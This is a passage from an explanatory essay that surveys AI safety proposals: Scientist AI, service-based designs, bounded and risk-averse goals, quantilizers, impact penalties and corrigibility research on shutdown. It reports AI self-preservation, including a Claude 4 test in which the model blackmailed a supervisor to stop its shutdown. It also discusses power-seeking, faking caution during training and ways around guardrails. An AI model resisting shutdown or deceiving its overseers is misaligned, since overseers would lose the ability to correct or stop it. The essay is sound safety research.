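P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

As an illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because very few of the ways to be wrong are coordinated enough to do serious harm, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal about consequences and could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes how large *R* or *C*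 is for a real network.

The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. It also does not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the older problem of getting an AI to report what it actually believes. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) says that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. According to the safety case, a network could still have beliefs that it cannot express in words.

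LawZero has not yet shown a working Scientist AI. The safety case lists what the data-rewriting software must do but does not include a finished algorithm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models, under about ten billion parameters, from scratch and to retrain larger existing models. The mathematical guarantee would apply only to models trained from scratch. He said that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale.

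LawZero has also published experiments on existing models. In one, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence in a text, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of these types of disturbance in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use the disturbances to recognise that it is being trained.

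### When a forecast changes the outcome

Advice can steer the people who follow it, even if the adviser has no goals. Suppose voters trust an AI so much that whichever candidate it favours has a 90% chance of winning. A 90% forecast would then be accurate for either candidate A or candidate B. Something other than accuracy must therefore determine which forecast the AI publishes, and that may also determine who wins the election.

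LawZero proposes asking instead how likely A would be to win if the system published a 90% forecast for A. This question has one correct answer, and so does the matching question about B. A separate program then uses rules that people can inspect to choose which forecast to publish, or publishes neither. The 2025 proposal also suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That removes the forecast's influence, but the answer may be wrong if people do see it.

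These methods move the choice from the model to whoever writes the rules, which is an improvement if other people can check the rules. The methods also require the system to be right about situations that never happen, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, raises a broader doubt about whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself.

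An adviser might also recommend giving AI more power. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The adviser could recommend this honestly, without wanting anything. A guardrail that checks for immediate harm would probably allow the plan, because handing over one more task rarely hurts anyone. And if people approve whatever the system advises, requiring their approval does little to preserve their control.

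### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed another alternative to a general AI agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many separate systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some of these services develop new ones, so together they could eventually do anything a general agent could do.

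Unlike Scientist AI, some of these services would act. A service that drives a car has a goal and the means to pursue it, but the goal ends when the passenger arrives, so the service has little use for more money. Drexler accepts that agents can be dangerous. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of these dangers is "assumed, not debated".

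Drexler's model is weakest at the boundaries between services. Large projects need someone to choose services, combine their results and deal with failures. Customers would pay for a system that did this for them, and that system would look a lot like a general agent. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents can be fairly safe on their own but warn that they could collude. Drexler's model also offers little protection against delegation pressure, because bounded services could replace human workers as thoroughly as a single general agent could.

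### Why tools turn into agents

The best-known objection to both proposals is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that systems confined to advice will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. The argument is partly economic, since an agent can finish a job before anyone has read an adviser's answer. Gwern also argues that choosing which data to study, which calculation to run or which database to search is itself a kind of action. A system trained to choose well should therefore learn and reason better, just as a chemist usually learns more by running new experiments than by only reading other people's notes.

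The argument about learning is the weaker of the two. Much of what language models know comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this works better than learning from rewards. He added that a predictor could learn from records of what any agent had done, and could suggest informative experiments without running them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that models a year or two earlier were extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page. They became useful agents only after a lot of extra training. So a system can learn a lot about the world without acting in it, but it may learn much less about how to get things done.

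The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. A small example is Claude Code, whose default mode now lets it skip requests for permission. Even science, where Bengio hopes an adviser would be most useful, is moving toward agents. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes early systems that propose hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next round.

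LawZero's plans are perhaps the best evidence for Gwern's argument. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that after the guardrail LawZero's next step would be an agentic Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, confirms that LawZero is already researching this. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and to meet a safety goal. The same network would choose actions and check them for harm, and training would discourage it from choosing actions where the check is unreliable. Such a system may be safer than today's agents, but it would act as well as advise, and the published guarantee does not cover it.

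Advisory systems can still be useful. Bengio and colleagues cite AI that predicts protein structures, which has advanced biology without acting as an agent. Such tools can compete with agents when the user needs only an answer, but they struggle when the user wants the whole job done.

### The cost of an adviser and the program around it

For companies to use Scientist AI voluntarily, its safety tax would have to be small. Wiblin estimated that adding it as a guardrail would double the computing power needed, because a company would have to train two models. Bengio said this was roughly right, but that a guardrail might need less computing power than the agent it checks because it specialises in predicting harm. However, the 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, which could otherwise find ways around it. A guardrail that uses less computing power may therefore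 fail against the most capable agents, which are the ones that most need checking.

If an adviser replaces an agent, the main drawback is the work that people still have to do. Bengio expects Scientist AI to make up for some of this by reasoning better, since a model that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. LawZero has not yet demonstrated this, and any loss of ability is hard to measure. Bengio said that the benchmark scores of most openly available models fell after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to the tests. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training might therefore be weak evidence of lost ability.

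The proposal also needs a way to stop people from turning the adviser into an agent. Without any change to the model, a short program could list possible actions, ask the adviser which is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system. Members of the public could ask only factual questions, not what an expert or other agent would do in their place, and another copy of the system would filter out harmful requests. These restrictions would stop the most obvious attempts, but "How likely is this trade to make a profit by Friday?" is a factual question, and a program could run an investment fund by asking thousands of questions like it.

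Filters also don't constrain people who have their own copy of the model. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on Bengio's earlier work, notes that no theorem about training can establish that nobody will add a program that turns the model into an agent. *LLMs as a planning overhang* adds that systems that are good at planning would speed up dangerous agents once those arrive, so a better adviser could make a later agent more dangerous. Developers would have to keep the model secure, and rivals would have to agree not to build agents. Without such an agreement, Scientist AI could still check other people's agents, but it would not replace them.

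## Goals that give less reason to gather resources

If companies are going to build agents anyway, they could give them goals that large amounts of money or computing power would do little to advance. An agent that only has to book a flight has little use for a billion dollars, whereas an agent told to maximise profit can always use more. Researchers have proposed several ways to write such goals, all of which assume that training can give a system the goal its designers wrote down. Most of the evidence from language models on this assumption concerns only one of the proposals, making agents averse to risk.

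### From 99% to 99.9%

The simplest proposal, giving the agent a target it can reach, can still leave it with a reason to gather resources. Suppose an agent has to make 1,000 paperclips, and its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected utility equals its chance of success. With one machine, that chance is 99%, because the machine might break or the agent might miscount. A second machine, spare metal and a camera for recounting raise it to 99.9%. Since its utility depends only on the paperclips, the agent prefers to have the extra equipment, and it could then try for 99.99%.

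A bounded goal makes the agent easier to deter. Suppose taking the equipment would raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, but with a risk *r* that people will catch the agent and switch it off before it finishes. Taking the equipment is worthwhile only if (1 − *r*) × 0.999 is more than 0.99, so a risk of about 0.9% is enough to deter the agent. An agent with an unlimited goal might accept a much higher risk for a large enough gain. But a very capable agent might be able to take the equipment at almost no risk. Deterrence also depends on the agent expecting to succeed without extra power. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that its owners will cancel the order, it has a lot to gain by stopping them.

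Another idea is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold. It has no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one that also passes. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a satisficer might even build a second system that maximises, since that is a very effective way to pass the threshold.

Designers could also limit how far into the future the agent cares about. For example, an agent that completes one task an hour might be able to double its speed by spending two hours getting more computing power. If it cares about the next ten hours, getting the computing power lets it complete 16 tasks instead of 10. If it cares about only the next three, it would complete two instead of three. Getting the computing power lets it complete more tasks only if it cares about more than the next four hours.

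A short enough horizon removes the reason to gather resources, but also the reason to do anything else whose benefits come later, such as writing code that will be easy to maintain next year. Companies that want month-long projects done will want agents that care about the whole month. The safe horizon also shrinks as agents become more capable. An agent that could get the same computing power in two minutes would benefit from it within any horizon longer than four minutes.

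### Agents that prefer a small, likely payment

Instead of stopping at a fixed target, an agent's utility could level off as it gets richer. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend a form of this that economists call constant absolute risk aversion:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

Here *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how quickly extra money loses its value. If *α* is 0.01, the first $100 gives the agent 63% of the maximum utility it could get from money, and $500 gives it more than 99%. It would rather have $40 for sure than a 50% chance of $100, which it values at about $38.

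The aim is to make an agent cheap to satisfy even if its other goals are wrong. Suppose an agent values *x* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*x*), so that no amount is worth more than 1 to it. It thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world and would end up with nothing if it failed, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. A promise of *x* dollars is therefore worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), which is more than 0.5 once *x* passes about $393. If the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is equivalent to paying it about 10 cents a day. An agent that valued resources in proportion to their amount would have to be promised about 98% of the world's resources.

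The deal works only if the agent thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so an agent that was almost certain to win would still rebel. Forethought accepts this, and hopes that weaker systems would take the deal and help align the stronger ones that follow. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an agent with a much larger *α* would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The problem of extra certainty also arises again, since an agent that cares about the number of paperclips in the world could make that number more predictable by taking control. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that slightly higher pay would outweigh this incentive.

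This approach pays AI systems to stop them from taking money themselves. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every running copy of a system. At 10 cents a day each, ten million copies would earn a million dollars a day, and copies with the same goal might pool their earnings. The proposal includes some vetting of what the systems buy, so it also relies on people who can recognise a dangerous purchase.

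### Choosing from what people would do

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses partly at random instead of always seeking the best action. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades a human trader might make. It ranks these by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to their original probabilities. If *q* is 10%, a fund's AI chooses from the best tenth of the trades a person might make. At 100% it imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions people might take.

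If the trusted distribution gives an action probability *D*, the quantilizer chooses that action with probability at most *D*/*q*, because keeping a fraction *q* of the distribution scales up whatever remains by 1/*q*. Multiplying each action's probability by the harm it does and adding up the results gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

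With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the people whose actions it samples from. If they cause a catastrophe once in a million trades, it causes one at most once in ten thousand. This holds even if nobody can tell which trades are catastrophic and every catastrophic trade ranks in the top 1%. Seizing control of a stock exchange might score extremely well, but people almost never do it, so the quantilizer rarely does it either.

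If a fund makes ten thousand trades, each with a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 63%, compared with 1% for the human traders. MIRI lists repeated choices as one of the situations that quantilizers handle badly. A quantilizer could restore the original bound by choosing a plan for the whole year at once, but someone would then have to supply a trustworthy distribution of year-long plans.

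The guarantee also depends on what the utility function leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it fails if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad. Large benefits might then cancel out large harms, making people's actions look harmless on average, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions while discarding the beneficial ones.

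Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of human play. Agents that maximised a flawed score learned to exploit it. In pinball, for example, one trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in all three games. However, only one quantilizer, with *q* at 1% in a game about a hopping robot, did much better than plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

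Most of a quantilizer's safety comes from its trusted distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyses quantilizers, among other decision-makers, and one that draws evenly from all possible outcomes still tends to keep its options open. A language model trained only to predict human writing might offer a better distribution. A developer could have it write 100 plans and carry out the one with the highest score, which would make any plan at most 100 times as likely to be carried out as if the model had written only one. But developers usually train language models further, after which the models' plans may no longer resemble what people would do.

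People's behaviour is also changing. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would not hand its work to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. But companies now hand work to AI agents every day, so this might be normal under a distribution based on current behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. It also warns that developers can keep improving performance by accepting more risk until the system fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble. A fund losing clients to a bolder rival would be tempted to do this by lowering *q*.

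### Penalties for gaining or losing abilities

Impact penalties let the agent pursue its task but charge it for changing other things along the way. The best-known version for limiting power is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced. Designers give the agent a set of extra goals, which it does not pursue, and penalise actions that change how well it could achieve them:

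Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at extra goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

*R* is the reward for the task, *λ* sets how strict the penalty is, and Scale is the total of the *Q* values after doing nothing.

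Suppose there are three extra goals, and the agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing. Ordering printer paper uses a little money, which lowers one score to 9, so the scaled penalty is 1/30. Using a one-off chance to copy the administrator's password raises all three scores to 20, so the scaled penalty is 30/30, or 1. With *λ* at 0.67, the default in the experiments, ordering the paper reduces the agent's reward by about 0.02, and copying the password reduces it by 0.67. The agent will copy the password only if doing so helps a great deal with the task.

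The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve the extra goals, so that the agent doesn't benefit from avoiding correction. An agent that hides from people who want to switch it off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to reach a square without permanently pushing a crate into a corner. Designers don't need to know which extra goals matter, and five randomly generated ones were enough to produce cautious behaviour in these tests.

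The baseline, which is what the agent compares its action with, is harder to choose. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes problems with two obvious baselines. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a weakness in the baseline that Turner and colleagues prefer.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
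|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent interferes with changes that would have happened anyway |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back |
| Doing nothing at this step | The agent opens a door, pays the penalty for a draught that will break a vase, and has no reason to close the door |

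Doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a motorway, which would crash if it did nothing. In chaotic environments, even ordinary actions have large and unpredictable effects. A strict penalty on such effects then stops the agent from acting at all, and a lenient one may allow real damage.

Comparing an action with doing nothing can also understate a gain in power. If the agent could copy the password as easily at the next step, doing nothing now barely reduces what it could achieve, so the penalty for copying it is tiny. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can disable its off-switch at either of its first two steps. With their default settings, disabling it at the first step brings a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being off would give 250. The simplest version of their agent failed this test. Comparing the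 results of longer periods of inaction can fix the problem, but the agent then needs a good model of what will happen.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents, using weaker models to score proposed actions. However, the method assumes that a safe fallback action exists, and it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

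Even with a perfect baseline, an impact penalty would make AI much less useful, because much of what people want from AI has a large impact. A cure for a disease, for example, would change what many people could do. To exempt such benefits, designers would have to specify which effects are good, and one of the main reasons to use an impact penalty was to avoid doing that.

### Human power as the objective

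An agent could also treat people's power as the thing to increase. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose this, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of desirable properties. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates *C*, the chance that the person would achieve it, reduced for any delay. With the settings they favour, the person's power in bits is

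*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose between four has 2 bits. Unreliable options count for little. If the only choice is between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and the person has 0 bits.

The system does not estimate what anyone wants, so losing an option reduces a person's power whether or not they wanted that option. This avoids a problem with the definition of control from Chin and colleagues, under which people can remain in control by wanting less.

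The system adds up power across people in a way that favours those who have least. At one setting, taking away a person's last choice between two options (1 bit of power) outweighs any gain to three others who also started with 1 bit each. The system also adds up power over time. Because the measure may be wrong, it maximises the result only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one.

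In simple models, this objective leads to some sensible behaviour. The system generally divides resources equally between two people, and if a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks them to confirm once before obeying. But Heitzig and Potham also list serious side effects. The system would try to protect its own existence, and it would usually disable a button that destroyed it but leave a pause button working. It might disable the pause button too if it thought people were too likely to press it, or if they relied heavily on its help. Its reason to refuse a pause grows as people hand over more work, so pressure to delegate could slowly turn a cooperative system into one that nobody can stop.

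The system might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are bad, since each would occur only when it increased human power as they measure it. That condition is not very reassuring, because people could score highly on this measure while depending completely on a system that runs the economy for them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it could start acting at random at any time, which would give it a reason to reduce this dependence. They also warn that it might learn a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world, and call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

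### Training models to be cautious

Developers cannot write one of these formulas directly into a language model, so they have to train the model on examples or descriptions and hope that it behaves the same way in new situations. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is relatively easy to train, because anyone with the formula can calculate which of two gambles the model should choose, whereas it can be hard to tell whether a model has followed complicated instructions.

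In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on hypothetical gambles with astronomical prizes. Before training, the model chose the cautious option, which stood for cooperating with people, in about 2% of the astronomical cases. The best training methods raised this to about 70%. This is a large improvement, but the model still took the gamble nearly a third of the time, which is too often for a reliable safeguard.

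Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to act as if the description were always in their prompt. The two Gemma models became almost as cautious as they were when actually given the description, but the two Qwen models improved much less. In a different test format, however, the best Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples, while for Gemma the examples worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles that were narrowly worth accepting under the formula. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, which suggests that the training does little harm to general ability, at least for models of this size.

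The training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues had not aimed for this effect, but it suggests that training can shorten a model's time horizon. The models became more careful about gambling for resources, but their interest in wealth stayed about the same and their interest in power changed only modestly. The findings about immediate rewards, wealth and power come from questionnaires, so they show only stated preferences. Some of the tests of risk aversion went a little further by requiring the model to act on its preference with a software tool, but an agent might still behave differently during a long task.

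Leading models already show some caution without this training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued gambles at about 5% less than their average payoff when the stakes were $10, and about 15% less at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%. Thornley and MacAskill have much stronger caution in mind. An agent with *α* at 0.01 would value a coin flip for $20 million at just $69. Because the models' discounts grow with the stakes, a test with small sums does not show how a model will behave when it manages a large fund.

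An AI system's most important choice is whether to take power when it has a real chance of success, and developers cannot safely recreate that choice in training. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a model that already had ambitious goals and understood it was in training might give cautious answers just to avoid being changed. The developers would then have a system with the wrong goal and good test scores. Even if they found out, they would have to retrain it or switch it off, and it would have a reason to stop them.

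## Systems that accept shutdown and correction

Developers who find that a model has the wrong goal can fix it only if the model lets them. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept shutdown and correction, and not to interfere with the means of carrying them out. It does not depend on the system having good goals, so it could serve as a backup if attempts to give the system modest goals fail. Corrigibility is difficult to achieve because most goals give a system a reason to resist shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals.

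### Four conditions

Nate Soares and colleagues set out what a corrigible agent would do in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions:

1. The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
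4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

An AI that runs an investment fund would meet the first condition if it stopped trading when the owners told it to. The second condition forbids it from hiding losses to keep the owners from wanting to stop it. The third requires it to repair a stop command that no longer reaches one of its servers. The fourth requires it to make sure that any new trading program it writes also obeys the stop command.

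Most later work deals with the narrower task of getting systems to accept shutdown, a crude correction that gives people time to make better ones. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be easy, since an agent that does nothing never resists shutdown.

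### The off-switch game

One way to make an agent accept shutdown is to leave it unsure about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants whatever is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. When considering an action, the AI can take it at once, bypassing the off switch; turn itself off; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off.

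Suppose the AI thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while being switched off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI has a reason to leave the switch alone because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action might either help or harm.

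Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This falls to 2 when *e* reaches 40%, and beyond that point the AI does better by acting at once. The same calculation works for other levels of confidence.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
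|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the AI benefits from deferring only while the person is wrong less often than the AI expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A very capable AI might come to treat every adult like the toddler. If it was also confidently mistaken about what people want, it would ignore them just when they needed to correct it. The AI has more reason to defer if people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in a more detailed version of the game.

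An AI may not accept shutdown even from a faultless person if it knows things the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system its code is written for. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, and old code fails on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

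The four combinations of old or new code and old or new system are equally likely. If the AI always asks first, the person does best to say no on the old system and yes on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. An AI whose only goal is to help would therefore bypass the person half the time. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. An AI that can pass on everything it has observed can safely leave the decision to the person, but this becomes harder the more the AI knows.

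All of this assumes that the AI's goal is to benefit the person. If its goal were instead to make as many paperclips as possible, a person's wish to switch it off would teach it nothing about how to make them, and so would give it no reason to accept shutdown.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to resistance

Thornley proves three theorems that apply whether or not the agent cares about people. The first concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it, where the choice affects only the chance that the button is pressed. If the agent meets six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent the press when it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press when it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed.

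Most of the conditions are hard to give up in a useful agent. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Its preferences also do not depend on which other options are available, and it does not care how probability is divided between two outcomes it likes equally. The remaining condition is that the agent does not mind the act of tampering with the button and cares only about the result.

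The first theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about the button, but the second suggests that such agents will be rare. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts before it shuts down, after either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values both exactly equally. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, and each preference is a possible reason to tamper with the button.

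Tampering with the shutdown button usually takes time and energy, which might deter an agent. But according to the third theorem, an agent that is ever willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, so patience makes it both more useful and harder to shut down.

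Thornley doubts that developers could ever be confident they had trained an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, because tampering is a complicated idea. It could include cutting a wire, copying oneself to another server or talking an operator out of a decision. An agent might dislike some of these and not others, or its dislike might be outweighed when the stakes were high.

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes the wrong situation, since nobody has asked the agent to shut down. His dog will eat something disgusting off the pavement if left to choose, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. It might then stop because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game, or because it cares about what people want. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do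 what we want, but Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem alone predicts disaster. But a request can change an agent's mind only after the agent receives it, and Thornley's agent can act before then. In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad also discusses, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

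### An agent that ignores how long it will run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes designing agents with incomplete preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent that wants paperclips prefers making five to four if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases. If shutdown comes at different times, the agent has no preference between the two cases, however many paperclips it makes in each.

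Real agents can rarely choose when they will be shut down, but they can make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that POST, together with some conditions that competent agents should meet anyway, makes an agent "neutral", meaning that it never sacrifices anything it values to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. Similarly, if an ice cream shop picked flavours by spinning a wheel, a customer with no favourite would not bribe the staff to rig it.

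Suppose people want to shut down an agent that makes paperclips. Resisting costs it one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent ignores the probabilities and compares resisting with allowing shutdown one column at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both columns, so it never resists. Thornley expects this reasoning to cover almost every case, because resisting nearly always uses up something the agent could have spent on its goal.

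Such an agent might still interfere with shutdown in some cases. It might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient, which is a reason to have several buttons. It might also build a robot in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf if it later gets good news. Thornley argues that such arrangements would usually take too many resources to be worthwhile. Other agents that it creates are also a concern, but Thornley replies that the easiest ones to make are copies of the original agent, which would be just as neutral.

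POST does not make an agent seek fewer resources. In one of Thornley's examples, a neutral agent passes up $1 for its user today to earn $3 later, although it might not run long enough to collect the $3. The same agent could build up capital for years, but it would not resist if its owners decided to stop it. POST therefore protects people's ability to reverse an accumulation of power but does little to prevent one.

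### Teaching neutrality in mazes

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) gives a training method, which many proposals for corrigible agents lack, and tests it on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. An agent plays the same grid world many times, and each time it can delay its shutdown by entering a particular square. Coins earn less reward if the agent has already chosen that length of run more often than the others. To earn the most reward, an agent has to mix the lengths and collect as many coins as it can within each, and the agents learned to do both.

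Neutrality has a score in these experiments, where P(*l*) is the chance that the agent's run has length *l*:

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) × log₂ P(*l*)

With two possible run lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0 for neutrality, one that splits its choices 90 to 10 scores about 0.47, and one that splits them evenly scores 1. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks this way and tested them in mazes they had not seen. These agents scored about 0.75. The share of coins they collected, out of those available in a run of the length they chose, was 11% to 18% higher than for conventionally trained agents.

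Cullen and colleagues then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between short and long runs. Afterwards they tested whether the models would give up points to make a late shutdown more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Training had never included such gambles, so the result supports Thornley's claim that POST leads to neutrality. But the test used multiple-choice questions, and a 30% chance of giving up points to avoid shutdown is still high for a safeguard. Llama also overgeneralized from its training, becoming less likely to delay shutdown even when doing so would have earned it more points at every run length.

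### Thorstad's complaint about the safety tax

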